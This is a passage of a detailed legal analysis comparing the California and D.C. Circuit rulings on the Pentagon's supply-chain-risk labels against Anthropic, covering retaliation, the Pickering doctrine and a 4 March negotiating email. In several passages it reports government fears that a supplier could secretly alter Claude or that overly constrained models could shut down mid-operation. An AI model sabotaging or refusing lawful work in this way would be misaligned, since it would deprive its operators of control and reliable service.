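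His argument has the same form as Lin's and the same weakness. Anthropic had held its limits and its opinions for years, so neither the limits nor the opinions alone can explain why Hegseth acted in late February. But that week, Amodei rejected a final demand and criticized the department for making it.

The kind of speech also matters. Katsas's opinion introduces the speech at issue as Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology", which the department had plainly tolerated. Lin was concerned with something narrower and more recent, Anthropic's public criticism of the department's bargaining position. Officials who tolerated an essay about democracies in general might still retaliate against a supplier that embarrassed them during a negotiation.

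Lin's next reason was that the record contains no worry about supply-chain risk until after the dispute became public. That is true of the documents, but they cover only a short time before the publicity. The talks began in the fall of 2025, but the emails start on 4 December and the press coverage in January. That leaves little more than a month of bargaining, part of it taken up by illness and the holidays. Hegseth was also quoted in the January and February coverage as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

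Michael has offered an earlier, private cause. He told the *All-In* podcast that the department was shocked to realize how much it relied on Anthropic, Fortune reported. This came after Anthropic asked Palantir about the January raid in Venezuela. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. If Michael is right, he had a reason for distrust unrelated to public criticism. But he gave this account in the week of the label, when he had a decision to defend. In his email of 14 January, soon after the raid, he said only that he hoped the two sides were getting closer. In his memo he mentioned the question last, as something that had made an already hostile posture worse.

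Lin also relied on what she considered a concession by the government. Its lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Accepting the department's terms would not have removed that danger, so Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by doing so.

Her conclusion goes further than the lawyers' concession. They admitted that the risk would have remained, but they did not say that Hegseth would have applied the label anyway. He had told Anthropic the opposite on 24 February, and the government said in an earlier filing that the measures would not have occurred if the company had agreed. Together, these statements mean that Hegseth would have dropped the label if Anthropic had signed, even though the supposed danger would have remained.

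That greatly weakens the claim that he was worried about sabotage, but it is much weaker evidence that he was punishing speech. An official who used the label as a threat to win a contract dispute would behave the same way, even if they did not care what Amodei told the newspapers.

### Two tracks or an expired deadline

The government argued that "if this were really about speech", the department would have stopped negotiating once Anthropic spoke out. Lin answered that the record showed two courses of action within the government at once. Michael and Amodei exchanged drafts by email until 4 March, apparently hoping for a deal. Meanwhile, Hegseth threatened the label during heavy press coverage of Anthropic's criticism, and the public penalties came the day after Amodei's statement.

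She reasoned that if officials had been punishing Anthropic for its private refusal, the private talks should have suffered. They had not, so she concluded that officials were punishing the company for the publicity. She thought the department might well have been willing to make a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. That would be consistent with retaliation, because an official can want a supplier's product and also want to make an example of the supplier.

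The rival explanation is that a deadline expired. In the passage quoted by Reason, Katsas wrote that the department acted only when the negotiations broke down. In his account, Hegseth set a deadline, Amodei published "a final, public refusal", and Hegseth announced the exclusion the next day, when he had said he would.

Sarah Heck's undisputed description of the 24 February meeting strengthens this explanation. Hegseth threatened the label and also said he would prevent Anthropic from partnering with the department, with anyone affiliated with it, or with any other agency. Three days later Trump and Hegseth announced almost exactly that. Lin treated the breadth of the penalty as a sign of retaliation, but Hegseth had described a penalty that broad two days before Amodei published his statement of 26 February, so he did not devise it in response to the statement. He had also made the penalty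 depend on whether Anthropic signed.

The threat also makes the two tracks look less separate. Hegseth made it at a meeting about contract terms, so at that point the punishment was part of the bargaining. Michael also worked on both tracks. He negotiated by email, attacked Amodei on X, and wrote the memo that justified the label.

The deadline does not rule out retaliation, however. By 24 February the New York Times had interviewed Amodei, and officials had been complaining about Anthropic to reporters for at least a week. One had already said the company would "pay a price". Anger at the publicity could have led officials to choose an unusually harsh threat. The expired deadline would then explain why the penalty came on 27 February, and the publicity would help to explain why Hegseth had threatened something so much worse than losing the contract. When Michael warned Anthropic by email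 in early February, he named the end of the relationship as the consequence.

That change between early and late February is the best support for Lin's inference, and half of that evidence comes from the emails. But by late February the talks had also gone on longer without success, and Hegseth had become personally involved by meeting Amodei. Either could have made the threat harsher.

The deadline explanation fits least well with the reasons the department wrote down. If Hegseth was simply carrying out a warning, Michael could have cited only the refusal, but he also cited the company's public statements several times. In his post, Hegseth likewise complained about both the contract and the company's rhetoric. The D.C. Circuit's April order, excerpted by the Volokh Conspiracy, called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the label. But a refusal can prompt a punishment that officials also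 want to inflict for other reasons.

The record supports the view that the deadline was the immediate trigger for the label and that publicity was a likely reason for its severity. It does not show clearly what Hegseth would have done if the refusal had reached him only by email. Under the test Lin applied, the government has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the public criticism, so it loses if that remains uncertain. But she decided the case without a trial, so she had to find that no reasonable person could accept the government's answer. The threat of 24 February is a substantial reason to think that some reasonable people would. In her First Amendment analysis, Lin places the threat amid the press coverage but does not explain why Hegseth made it depend on a signature if he wanted to punish speech.

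### The Pickering doctrine

The government also argued that if Lin found that speech was a motive, she should judge the case under the *Pickering* doctrine, which gives the government more freedom to act on the speech of people who work for it.

The doctrine comes from a 1968 Supreme Court case about a teacher whose school board fired him for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. The Court weighed a citizen's right to speak on public questions against an employer's need to run an organization. In *Umbehr* (1996), it extended the same test to independent contractors, in a case brought by a Kansas trash hauler who said a county had ended his contract because he criticized its board.

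Under *Pickering*, the plaintiff must first show much the same things as in an ordinary retaliation case, but his speech must be on a matter of public concern. The government can still defend itself by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. It can also win by showing that its legitimate interests outweigh the plaintiff's right to speak. This last defense appealed to the department because the department could admit that Anthropic's speech had played a part and still argue that national security justified its response.

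At the hearing, Lin pressed Harlow on the doctrine's limits. In Parloff's account, Harlow agreed that it would not cover more general regulatory power, but said it clearly covered ending a contract, even if other contractors took that as a warning. Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, said *Pickering* was meant for employees and for relationships closely resembling employment. He argued that supplying frontier AI to the military was nothing like an employee's work, nor were the measures anything like the daily management of a workplace.

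Lin held that the doctrine did not apply because the government had acted as a sovereign, not as a customer. Trump had permanently barred Anthropic from all federal agencies. Hegseth had forbidden every military contractor to do any business with the company, which Lin called a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on third parties to shun the target. An employer can dismiss a worker but cannot order other businesses not to hire him. Lin added that officials had made a public example of Anthropic. Making an example of one company deters others, and deterring a whole industry is closer to regulating it than to choosing a supplier.

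This part of Lin's reasoning depends on judging the three measures together. Harlow wanted her to look at them separately, since each official had different powers and the government was "not a monolith". He said the boycott was no longer part of the case because Hegseth had no legal authority for it. Lin wrote that the government had conceded the measures must be viewed as a whole, although in Parloff's account Harlow resisted the idea at some length. If a judge looked only at the formal label, which excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems, the argument for applying *Pickering* would be much stronger, because it normally covers decisions such as refusing to award a contract.

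Lin was right, however, to be suspicious of separating the label from the boycott. Hegseth announced both in the same post and never withdrew the post. At the March hearing, government lawyers declined to agree to an order blocking the boycott. A contractor that read the post had no reason to doubt that Hegseth meant it.

Lin concluded that Anthropic would win under *Pickering* anyway. The government argued that a supplier cannot turn a contract dispute into a matter of public concern by taking it to the press. She replied that Anthropic was discussing how far the government should go in using frontier AI, which affects far more people than the parties to one contract.

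In balancing the interests, she accepted that national security was important but found that the measures went far beyond any effort to reduce the risk of a poisoned model. Trump's order covered agencies with no part in national security, and the boycott applied to companies whose dealings with Anthropic were unrelated to the military. In her view, no reasonable factfinder could call this a "reasonable and effective" way to protect military systems.

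Here too Lin relied heavily on the breadth of the measures, which would count for less in a case about the formal label alone. Lin also relied on official conduct that did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, and Michael told Amodei on 4 March that a deal was close. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity. Harlow objected that dealings after the label were outside the administrative record. Lin considered them because constitutional claims are not confined to that record, and because what officials do after a decision can show what they believed when they made it.

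## What the "very close" email shows

One possible motive for the label is anger at Anthropic over its refusal or its publicity. The department said it applied the label because it feared Anthropic might tamper with Claude. The best-known evidence that officials did not believe their own warning is the email Emil Michael sent on 4 March. Two days earlier, he had written in his memo that Anthropic was "hostile" and that the risk it posed was "fully mature". Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her August order that the email was "difficult to square" with those words.

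### The week of 2 March

Hegseth announced the label on Friday, 27 February, and Michael had his memo ready on the next business day. The memo had no date at first, so Lin asked government lawyers in March when Michael had finished it. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, Michael answered in a sworn declaration that he had signed it on Monday, 2 March.

By Tuesday, 3 March, the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer had recommended the label based on the memo. Hegseth signed it and sent six identical notices to congressional committees. That night Amodei sent Michael another piece of contract language.

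On the morning of Wednesday, 4 March, Michael replied that the two sides were very close. Hegseth's letter reached Anthropic the same day. The label took effect immediately, and the company had thirty days to appeal to the department.

In an order on Thursday, 5 March, the chief information officer gave the department's offices 180 days to take Anthropic's products off "all DoW systems and networks" and told them to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

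Michael sent the email five days after Hegseth announced the label and a day after he signed it. Michael was therefore still bargaining with a company that his department had already labeled, which is harder to explain if the label reflected a real fear. Some accounts put these events in the wrong order. In a post that *Anthropic vs DoW 6* reproduces, Parloff wrote that Michael had sent the email "just hours before" Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk, which would mean that Hegseth wrecked a nearly finished deal.

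### One phrase about surveillance

In a single-paragraph email, Michael thanked Amodei for being fast and said he had been able to remove the word "unlawful" from a section on bulk collection. He then asked for one change, which was for the contract to read "in accordance with" instead of "only as permitted under". He added that the department had made "significant concessions" and that he was running out of time.

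Dropping "unlawful" was a real concession, because a ban on unlawful bulk collection forbids only what the law already forbids. Without that word, the ban could also cover the legal purchase and analysis of Americans' data. But the phrase Michael wanted, "in accordance with" the law, may have weakened the concession. It may require only that no law forbids what the department is doing, whereas "only as permitted under" suggests that the department must find a law that allows it. Amodei complained that surveillance law has gaps, so whether a gap counts as permission could matter a good deal. However, Michael quoted only fragments of the clause, and the full text might support another reading.

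He did not mention weapons, and he called the new phrase "the only change we would require", so the two sides had apparently settled the wording on autonomous weapons, or at least stopped arguing about it.

Michael cared about the surveillance clause. In a 5 March interview for Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic deal culture clash* (2026), he complained that AI companies buy databases and "scrape the internet at mass scale" but wanted to stop him from doing the same. According to the article, the department uses commercial data to build intelligence profiles. The last unresolved phrase therefore affected work the department was doing and wanted to continue.

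Hegseth might also have rejected the deal. Later in March, a source familiar with his thinking told Axios that there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted "any lawful use", so a contract that restricted some lawful data collection might not have satisfied him. People at Anthropic, or advising Amodei, told Axios that they had nearly reached an agreement, but they were judging by their talks with Michael.

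### Michael's denials

On 5 March Bloomberg Government reported that Amodei had resumed talks with the Pentagon. The same day, Michael wrote on X that he wanted to "end all speculation" and that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic. Axios later printed this denial alongside the email.

The denial may have been true when he wrote it. Between his email and the denial, Anthropic had received the letter and The Information had published Amodei's angry memo to staff. In his 5 March statement, Amodei also wrote that the talks had been going on "over the last several days" and had covered both a contract that kept the two limits and a smooth handover if the two sides could not agree. He apologized for the tone of the leaked memo and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during a transition. Lin's order cites no reply from Amodei to the 4 March email, so it is unclear which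 side ended the talks.

Michael's interview is harder to reconcile with his email. He described three months of "knockdown, drag-out negotiations" and said Anthropic "just couldn't get there". The published account does not mention that he had asked for one wording change the day before. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, he called the lawsuit an "expected reaction" and said it would not change the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

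When Anthropic filed the email in court later that month, Michael accused the company on X of "pulling out all the stops to mislead" and claimed that its head of policy, Sarah Heck, had "begged" to know how Anthropic could fix its behavior. He did not deny writing the email. He was more careful in his sworn declaration of 24 March, where he said that "ongoing discussions do not undermine" the department's findings and that Anthropic had never agreed to the terms the department required.

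### Whether Michael believed his memo

An official who expected a supplier to sabotage military systems would be unlikely to offer it a new contract two days later. Michael also did not use the email to ask for anything that would have guarded against sabotage, such as more testing, access to Anthropic's training methods or a promise to disclose new restrictions. Changing a phrase about data collection would not protect against a hidden defect in the model.

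His interview with Pirate Wires strengthens the contradiction. He said the "trigger point" came when an Anthropic executive asked about Claude's role in the January raid in Venezuela. He took the question to imply that the company might "pull that software at any time" or add a guardrail that would stop an operation, and he called this "incredibly scary". If he had felt that way since the raid, he spent weeks negotiating with a company he thought might endanger soldiers' lives, and on 4 March he was ready to sign with it.

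There is some evidence that Michael held a milder version of the fear. In late February, before he wrote the memo, he described the document of principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude as a corporate plot in a post on X, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). So he already objected to the values that Anthropic builds into Claude, but this doesn't show that he expected Anthropic to sabotage it.

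Michael wrote both the "very close" email and the risk assessment, so his optimism in the first is relevant to the fears he expressed in the second. It would reveal little if another official in the department of three million people had written the assessment. Under the department's regulations, the assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, who was not negotiating the contract. Michael explained in a declaration that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganizations in 2025 because of its expertise. Lin replied that he had not claimed that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable or that anyone had amended the regulation, and she held that the department had broken its own rule.

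Michael's expertise was a fair reason to consult him, and he had dealt with Anthropic for months. But he had called the company's chief executive a liar a few days before assessing it, and the label put pressure on Anthropic in its negotiation with him. An assessor from the intelligence office would have had less reason to treat an unpleasant negotiation as a security risk.

The email is weaker evidence about Hegseth, who made the decision. Nothing in Lin's order indicates that Hegseth approved Michael's draft or knew about it. He could have believed a memo whose author had exaggerated.

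### Hegseth's other threat

Hegseth's conduct is better evidence of what he believed. On 24 February he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Lin reasoned that this threat treated the company as essential to national security, which is inconsistent with a fear that it would sabotage the military. Forcing Anthropic to deliver Claude would also have been reckless if he feared hidden changes to it, because a supplier under compulsion has more reason to tamper with its product than a willing one.

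The government could answer that a product can be both essential and dangerous, and that relying on a single supplier makes the danger worse. It could also say that Hegseth had not yet seen Michael's analysis. But in that case he became afraid of sabotage between 24 February and 3 March, when Anthropic's main acts were to reject the department's last offer and to criticize it publicly. The December meeting, the question about the raid and much of the press coverage came before Hegseth made his threat.

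The department's paperwork also came late. Apart from a vendor's report dated 26 February, every document the department offered in support of the label dates from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit. Government lawyers argued that an official may favor a result before the formal process begins. They cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court let an agency confirm a policy choice it had already made. Michael had one business day, whereas the agency in that case, Lin pointed out, had spent six weeks reconsidering.

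Speed alone would prove little, because a real emergency requires it, but the six-month transition suggests that Hegseth did not think he faced one.

### The Mythos talks

Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic after the label. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would want such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

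At the July hearing, Lin asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude. In Parloff's account, Harlow, for the government, objected that the question called for confidential information. Lin asked whether people's later actions can sometimes reveal their intent. Harlow said he appreciated the point but was not authorized to give a substantive answer that day, and asked for a week to prepare one. Mongan, for Anthropic, agreed that the later conduct was relevant but did not want the issue to delay the ruling.

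The Mythos talks are weaker evidence than the email because they involved different officials and a different model. Lin had also suspended the California label by then, although the Section 4713 label remained in force. An agency might reasonably accept a risk in a tool for finding software flaws that it would not accept in a weapon. But the government's theory that Anthropic could secretly corrupt a future model also applies to Mythos, and a saboteur would have reason to supply a tool that the government uses to look for holes in its own networks.

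### Other explanations for the email

Government lawyers cited the continued talks as proof that speech was not the issue, but Lin rejected that argument. The argument helps them dispute that speech was a substantial motive, but makes it harder to show that the government would have applied the label even without the speech.

The department said it applied the label because it could not trust Anthropic. The more willing Michael was to sign a contract, the less convincing that reason is.

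Michael's explanation was that the department would consider any information that might justify changing the label. On this view, a deal might have reduced the risk, because signing would have shown that Anthropic was willing to leave military decisions to the military, and officials could reasonably have trusted it more. This explanation fits Michael's claim in the memo that the company's contract terms were themselves a danger. It would also help the government under the retaliation test, because it ties the label to the terms rather than the publicity.

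However, this explanation undermines the government's later case, because signing an agreement would not stop Anthropic from corrupting a future model. The draft Michael was ready to accept also contained at least some of the restrictions that had supposedly made Anthropic dangerous. If he thought a few wording concessions could make the company safe, it is hard to describe the risk as "fully mature".

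The label may also have been meant as bargaining pressure. Hegseth had presented it as the penalty for not signing, and Anthropic had thirty days to appeal, so it could still hope to have the label lifted. Michael's remark that he was running out of time sounds like something a negotiator would say when trying to close a deal before someone else ends the talks. Bargaining pressure explains the email better than a fear of sabotage does.

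Government lawyers could not easily argue that Hegseth used the label as leverage, because Section 3252 permits an exclusion to protect national security systems, not to win better contract terms. If leverage was his motive, the security finding was a pretext and the label was illegal. But that motive would help the government against the retaliation claim, since an official who only wanted a signed contract would have put the same pressure on a company that refused quietly. Anthropic could then win its statutory claim but lose its First Amendment claim, unless its refusal itself counted as speech.

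But a threat is most useful before anyone carries it out. Hegseth could have extended his deadline by a week while Michael and Amodei finished the draft. Instead he announced the label and called the decision final, and Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Those posts made a deal harder to reach, so they are difficult to explain as only a negotiating tactic.

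### How Lin was able to use the email

Press accounts of the 4 March email rarely mention that it is not in the administrative record. The department had an ordinary reason to leave it out, because Hegseth had signed the label a day earlier. But it had added other documents from after the signing that helped its case, including Michael's two March declarations and the article about Amodei's leaked memo.

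According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic asked Lin on 10 June to consider evidence from outside the record. She granted the request in her August ruling. Ninth Circuit precedent allows such evidence when a plaintiff shows that the agency acted in bad faith, and pretext is a standard example of bad faith. Lin first found significant evidence of pretext in the department's own record, including the rushed process and the changing explanations, so she did not need the email to prove the bad faith required to admit it. She then admitted the email as further support and wrote twice that it was "not necessary" to her conclusion.

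She made that remark in her ruling under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give their genuine reasons. Her main precedent was *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the official explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence of how officials had decided. Under that rule, a judge can set aside a decision because the stated reason is contrived, without determining the real one. The email is strong evidence that the stated reason for the label was contrived.

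The First Amendment claim is not confined to the record, so Lin did not need the bad-faith exception to consider the email. She cited it there when she weighed the department's security interest under *Pickering*, and she did not call it unnecessary. But the retaliation claim required Anthropic to prove a particular motive. Michael's offer casts doubt on the fear of sabotage, but it does not show whether officials were punishing criticism or trying to force Anthropic to sign. Lin wrote that his continued efforts to reach a deal reinforced her finding of retaliation for speech. She had to rely on the posts of 27 February and Michael's complaints about the press for evidence that the speech itself had angered officials.

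## Why two courts reached opposite results

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in April and September. Both courts were reviewing labels that Hegseth applied on the same day, after the same dispute and largely based on the same memo by Emil Michael. The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, so both courts can be right about the statutes, but it is much harder for both to be right about motive.

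### The California rulings

Lin called the government's theory "Orwellian" when she granted the preliminary injunction on 26 March. *Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) singles out that word when comparing her order with the one from Washington.

On 27 August, Lin issued a final ruling that gave Anthropic all the relief it wanted, according to Gellis and Masnick in *supply chain risk*, a page on the technology blog Techdirt. She issued a permanent injunction, which forbids officials to enforce the label, and also vacated the label, which cancels it outright. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment, had denied Anthropic the hearing that the Fifth Amendment required, and had acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act.

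Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his own authority, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) noted. (CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief on Anthropic's side.) The loss had little effect on the company, because Lin still blocked Trump's order to the federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

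Lin's ruling left the department free to stop using Claude, choose another supplier, or insist on "all lawful uses" in its next contract. The department also still had the Section 4713 label, which she had no power to review. Government lawyers soon told the D.C. Circuit that the two labels were "distinct agency actions" and that the California decision did not help Anthropic there, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (3 September 2026).

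### April and May in Washington

In March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 label while the case went on. The judges refused on 8 April. Their ruling was four pages long, compared with Lin's 43, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They mainly weighed the harm to Anthropic's business against the harm of judges managing military technology in wartime.

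The Washington judges also said Anthropic had not shown that its speech had been chilled, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In California, the government did not dispute the chilling effect. Lin's test concerns how an ordinary speaker would react, while the Washington judges looked at the harm Anthropic itself would suffer while waiting for their ruling, and the company had clearly kept speaking.

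The April order is poor evidence of what the judges thought about motive. It was unsigned and came from all three of them, including Karen Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic. They also agreed to speed up the case and heard argument less than six weeks later.

At the argument on 19 May, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, Bloomberg Government reported. Henderson called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the government". She told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of maliciousness "despite the best efforts" of Michael, Axios reported. The three judges split the same way in September.

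Before ruling, the court twice asked for more briefs. The first order came two days after the argument, according to the docket compiled by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Hegseth then reaffirmed the label on 3 June, Anthropic filed its second petition, and the court joined the two cases and ordered another round, which Henderson would have refused. The majority later used the reaffirmation to dispose of Anthropic's complaint about notice.

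### The majority's reading of Section 4713

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit denied both petitions by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. The Clearinghouse gives two citations for it, 192 F.4th 537 and 147 F.4th 537. The second must be wrong, because volume 147 contains decisions from 2025.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the list describes the acts of hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns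 on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both remarks.

The motive that Katsas set aside here was Anthropic's. Hegseth's motive still mattered to the First Amendment claim, which he took up separately.

Katsas's definition left the government with much less to prove. He relied on Anthropic's description of how it restricts Claude, including by training the model on a set of principles and disabling help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The company answered that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", a point that had badly hurt the department's case in California. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes every new version in training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

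The worry about future versions, which Lin saw as a sign of shifting explanations, became a main reason for upholding the label. Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

### Deference and the missing notice

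Katsas wrote that judges owe "more deference" to the department when a case involves "assessments of national security". That deference helped the government most on whether milder measures were available. Before excluding a supplier under Section 4713, an agency head must find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Anthropic listed several, the first of which was simply ending the contract.

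The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. It also took seriously what Katsas called the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But a clean break will nearly always be simpler, so if convenience is enough to justify one, the requirement to consider milder measures does little to restrain an agency.

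Section 4713 also entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the agency head decides, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth claimed urgency and acted before giving Anthropic that chance. The department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. Katsas held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had already made its case and failed, so he did not need to decide whether the claim of urgency was sound.

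The claim that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind assumes he would have been as hard to persuade in February as in June, when he had a public decision to defend and two lawsuits to fight. An earlier hearing is meant to reach an official before he commits himself.

The two courts reached opposite conclusions on the constitutional version of this claim. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before the government acted, while Katsas held that a prompt hearing afterward was enough because the department had to move quickly. They may have differed partly because Lin's case also included a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors.

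### How Katsas treated the retaliation claim

Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its protected speech had caused "materially adverse action" by the government. He agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy about the safe use of AI, and that the exclusion was plainly adverse. But Anthropic lost because, as he wrote in the passage printed by Reason, he could "discern no causal connection between the two".

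Katsas's main reason was that the department tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years and acted only when the company rejected its final demand. Lin treated Hegseth's post of 27 February as close to a confession, but Katsas called its language "pungent" and said that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive has acted lawfully. He also thought the post was mostly about the contract, quoting its complaints about access and veto power and its description of Anthropic's conduct as a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

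General caution about official rhetoric is a weak reason to discount this post. Hegseth announced the penalty in it, and the explanation an official gives when announcing his own act is normally among the best evidence of his motive.

Katsas also treated the refusal and the speech as alternatives, although Michael had held both the refusal and the company's behavior in the press against Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, Katsas took three reasons from the memo: the refusal, Anthropic's ability to alter the model, and the executive's question about a military operation. He did not include the complaint about the press or mention it in his discussion of retaliation.

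He ended by saying that the department was free to stop dealing with a supplier it saw as a security risk, which Anthropic had never disputed.

### The emails in the Washington case

Katsas also does not mention the emails between Amodei and Michael when he discusses retaliation. His chronology runs from Hegseth's meeting with Amodei on 24 February, through the refusal and the post, to the formal determination on 3 March, the day before Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close".

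The docket does not show whether the emails were in the Washington record. Anthropic filed its main brief and a 422-page appendix on 22 April, more than two months before the department put the correspondence on the docket in California, although the 4 March email had been public since March. Anthropic filed another short brief on 6 July, six days after the emails came out, so it had at least one opportunity to raise them.

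The emails would probably not have changed Katsas's view of the cause. He thought the dispute was about a contract term, and the correspondence is almost entirely about contract terms. A friendly message from an official who still hoped for a signed agreement fits that account well.

The 4 March email is harder to reconcile with another part of his opinion. On 3 March Hegseth certified that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The next morning Michael was apparently prepared to accept a contract once one phrase was settled, and a contract is a less intrusive measure than an exclusion.

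### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought Hegseth had no power under Section 4713 to exclude Anthropic. The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly says she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply-chain risk, when she wrote the opposite. Because she did not reach the First Amendment claim, her dissent does not support Anthropic on motive. No judge in Washington accepted the retaliation claim.

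She thought "manipulate", the general term at the end of the list, should cover the same kind of acts as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describe "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also argued from the law's history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

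Her practical objection is the stronger one. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor able and willing to enforce its restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product. Whoever replaces Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so the department could label any of them under this definition.

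The wording gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before one item in the list and not before the others, and it wrote "any person" in Section 4713 where Section 3252, an older law on the same subject, has "an adversary". It is reasonable to think the change was deliberate. But "any person" defines only who can create a risk. Henderson's reading would cover an American employee bribed to plant a flaw, who is a person but not a foreign adversary.

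*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words described a different kind of threat. CCIA warned that the decision could turn a safeguard against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. Its members sell technology to the government, so it has an interest in the narrower reading, but they are also the companies that would be subject to the wider one.

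### Which difference decided the outcome

The two courts applied laws that define a supply-chain risk differently, which explains most of the split. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" may do to "subvert" a system, and Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic was an adversary or had planned any subversion. In the D.C. Circuit, Katsas applied a broader law, whose definition uses the words "any person" and "manipulate". He wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and held only that they did not control a case under the broader one.

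The definition also affected how each court saw motive. Under Section 3252 as Lin read it, openly refusing a contract term is not a supply-chain risk, so the government could not defend the label by saying that Hegseth applied it because Anthropic refused. It had to say that he feared sabotage, with little evidence that he did. That stated reason looked false to Lin, and angry public posts suggested a different one.

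Katsas read Section 4713 to mean that a supplier's insistence on its own restrictions is itself a large part of the risk. On that reading, Anthropic's refusal was a lawful reason for the label, and both sides agreed that Anthropic had refused. The government no longer had to convince anyone that Anthropic was a saboteur. Because the refusal was an honest and sufficient explanation, the majority had much less reason to look for a hidden motive.

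This does not account for the whole disagreement. A lawful reason does not excuse an official who acted because of speech, so Katsas still had to decide what caused the label, and he decided it differently from Lin. Three other things pushed them apart:

- **The measures under review.** Lin considered the label together with Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, and their sheer breadth was some of her best evidence of a wish to punish. Katsas was reviewing only the department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain.
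- **The burden of proof.** Lin held that speech was a substantial motive and then made the government prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove cause and found that it had not, so he never put the government to that proof.
- **The evidence.** Lin used material from outside the administrative record, including the 4 March email and the later talks about the Mythos model. Katsas stopped his account of the department's motive at 3 March.

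Deference explains less of the difference between the rulings than it seems to. Lin was willing to give the department "maximum deference" on security but still ruled against it because she found no facts to defer to. Katsas could rely on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. If he had needed evidence of planned sabotage, he would have had the same four-page memo as Lin, which even a very deferential judge might have found thin.

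Neither court heard a witness on motive. In California the parties agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, according to Lawfare, and a federal appeals court does not take testimony. So nobody cross-examined Michael about his memo or asked Hegseth under oath why he signed it. Lin wrote that the "undisputed record" showed retaliation, while Katsas wrote that "the record makes clear" there was none. Since the two judges drew such confident and opposite conclusions about the same few weeks, the written evidence is probably less conclusive than either claimed.

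### The cases in December 2026

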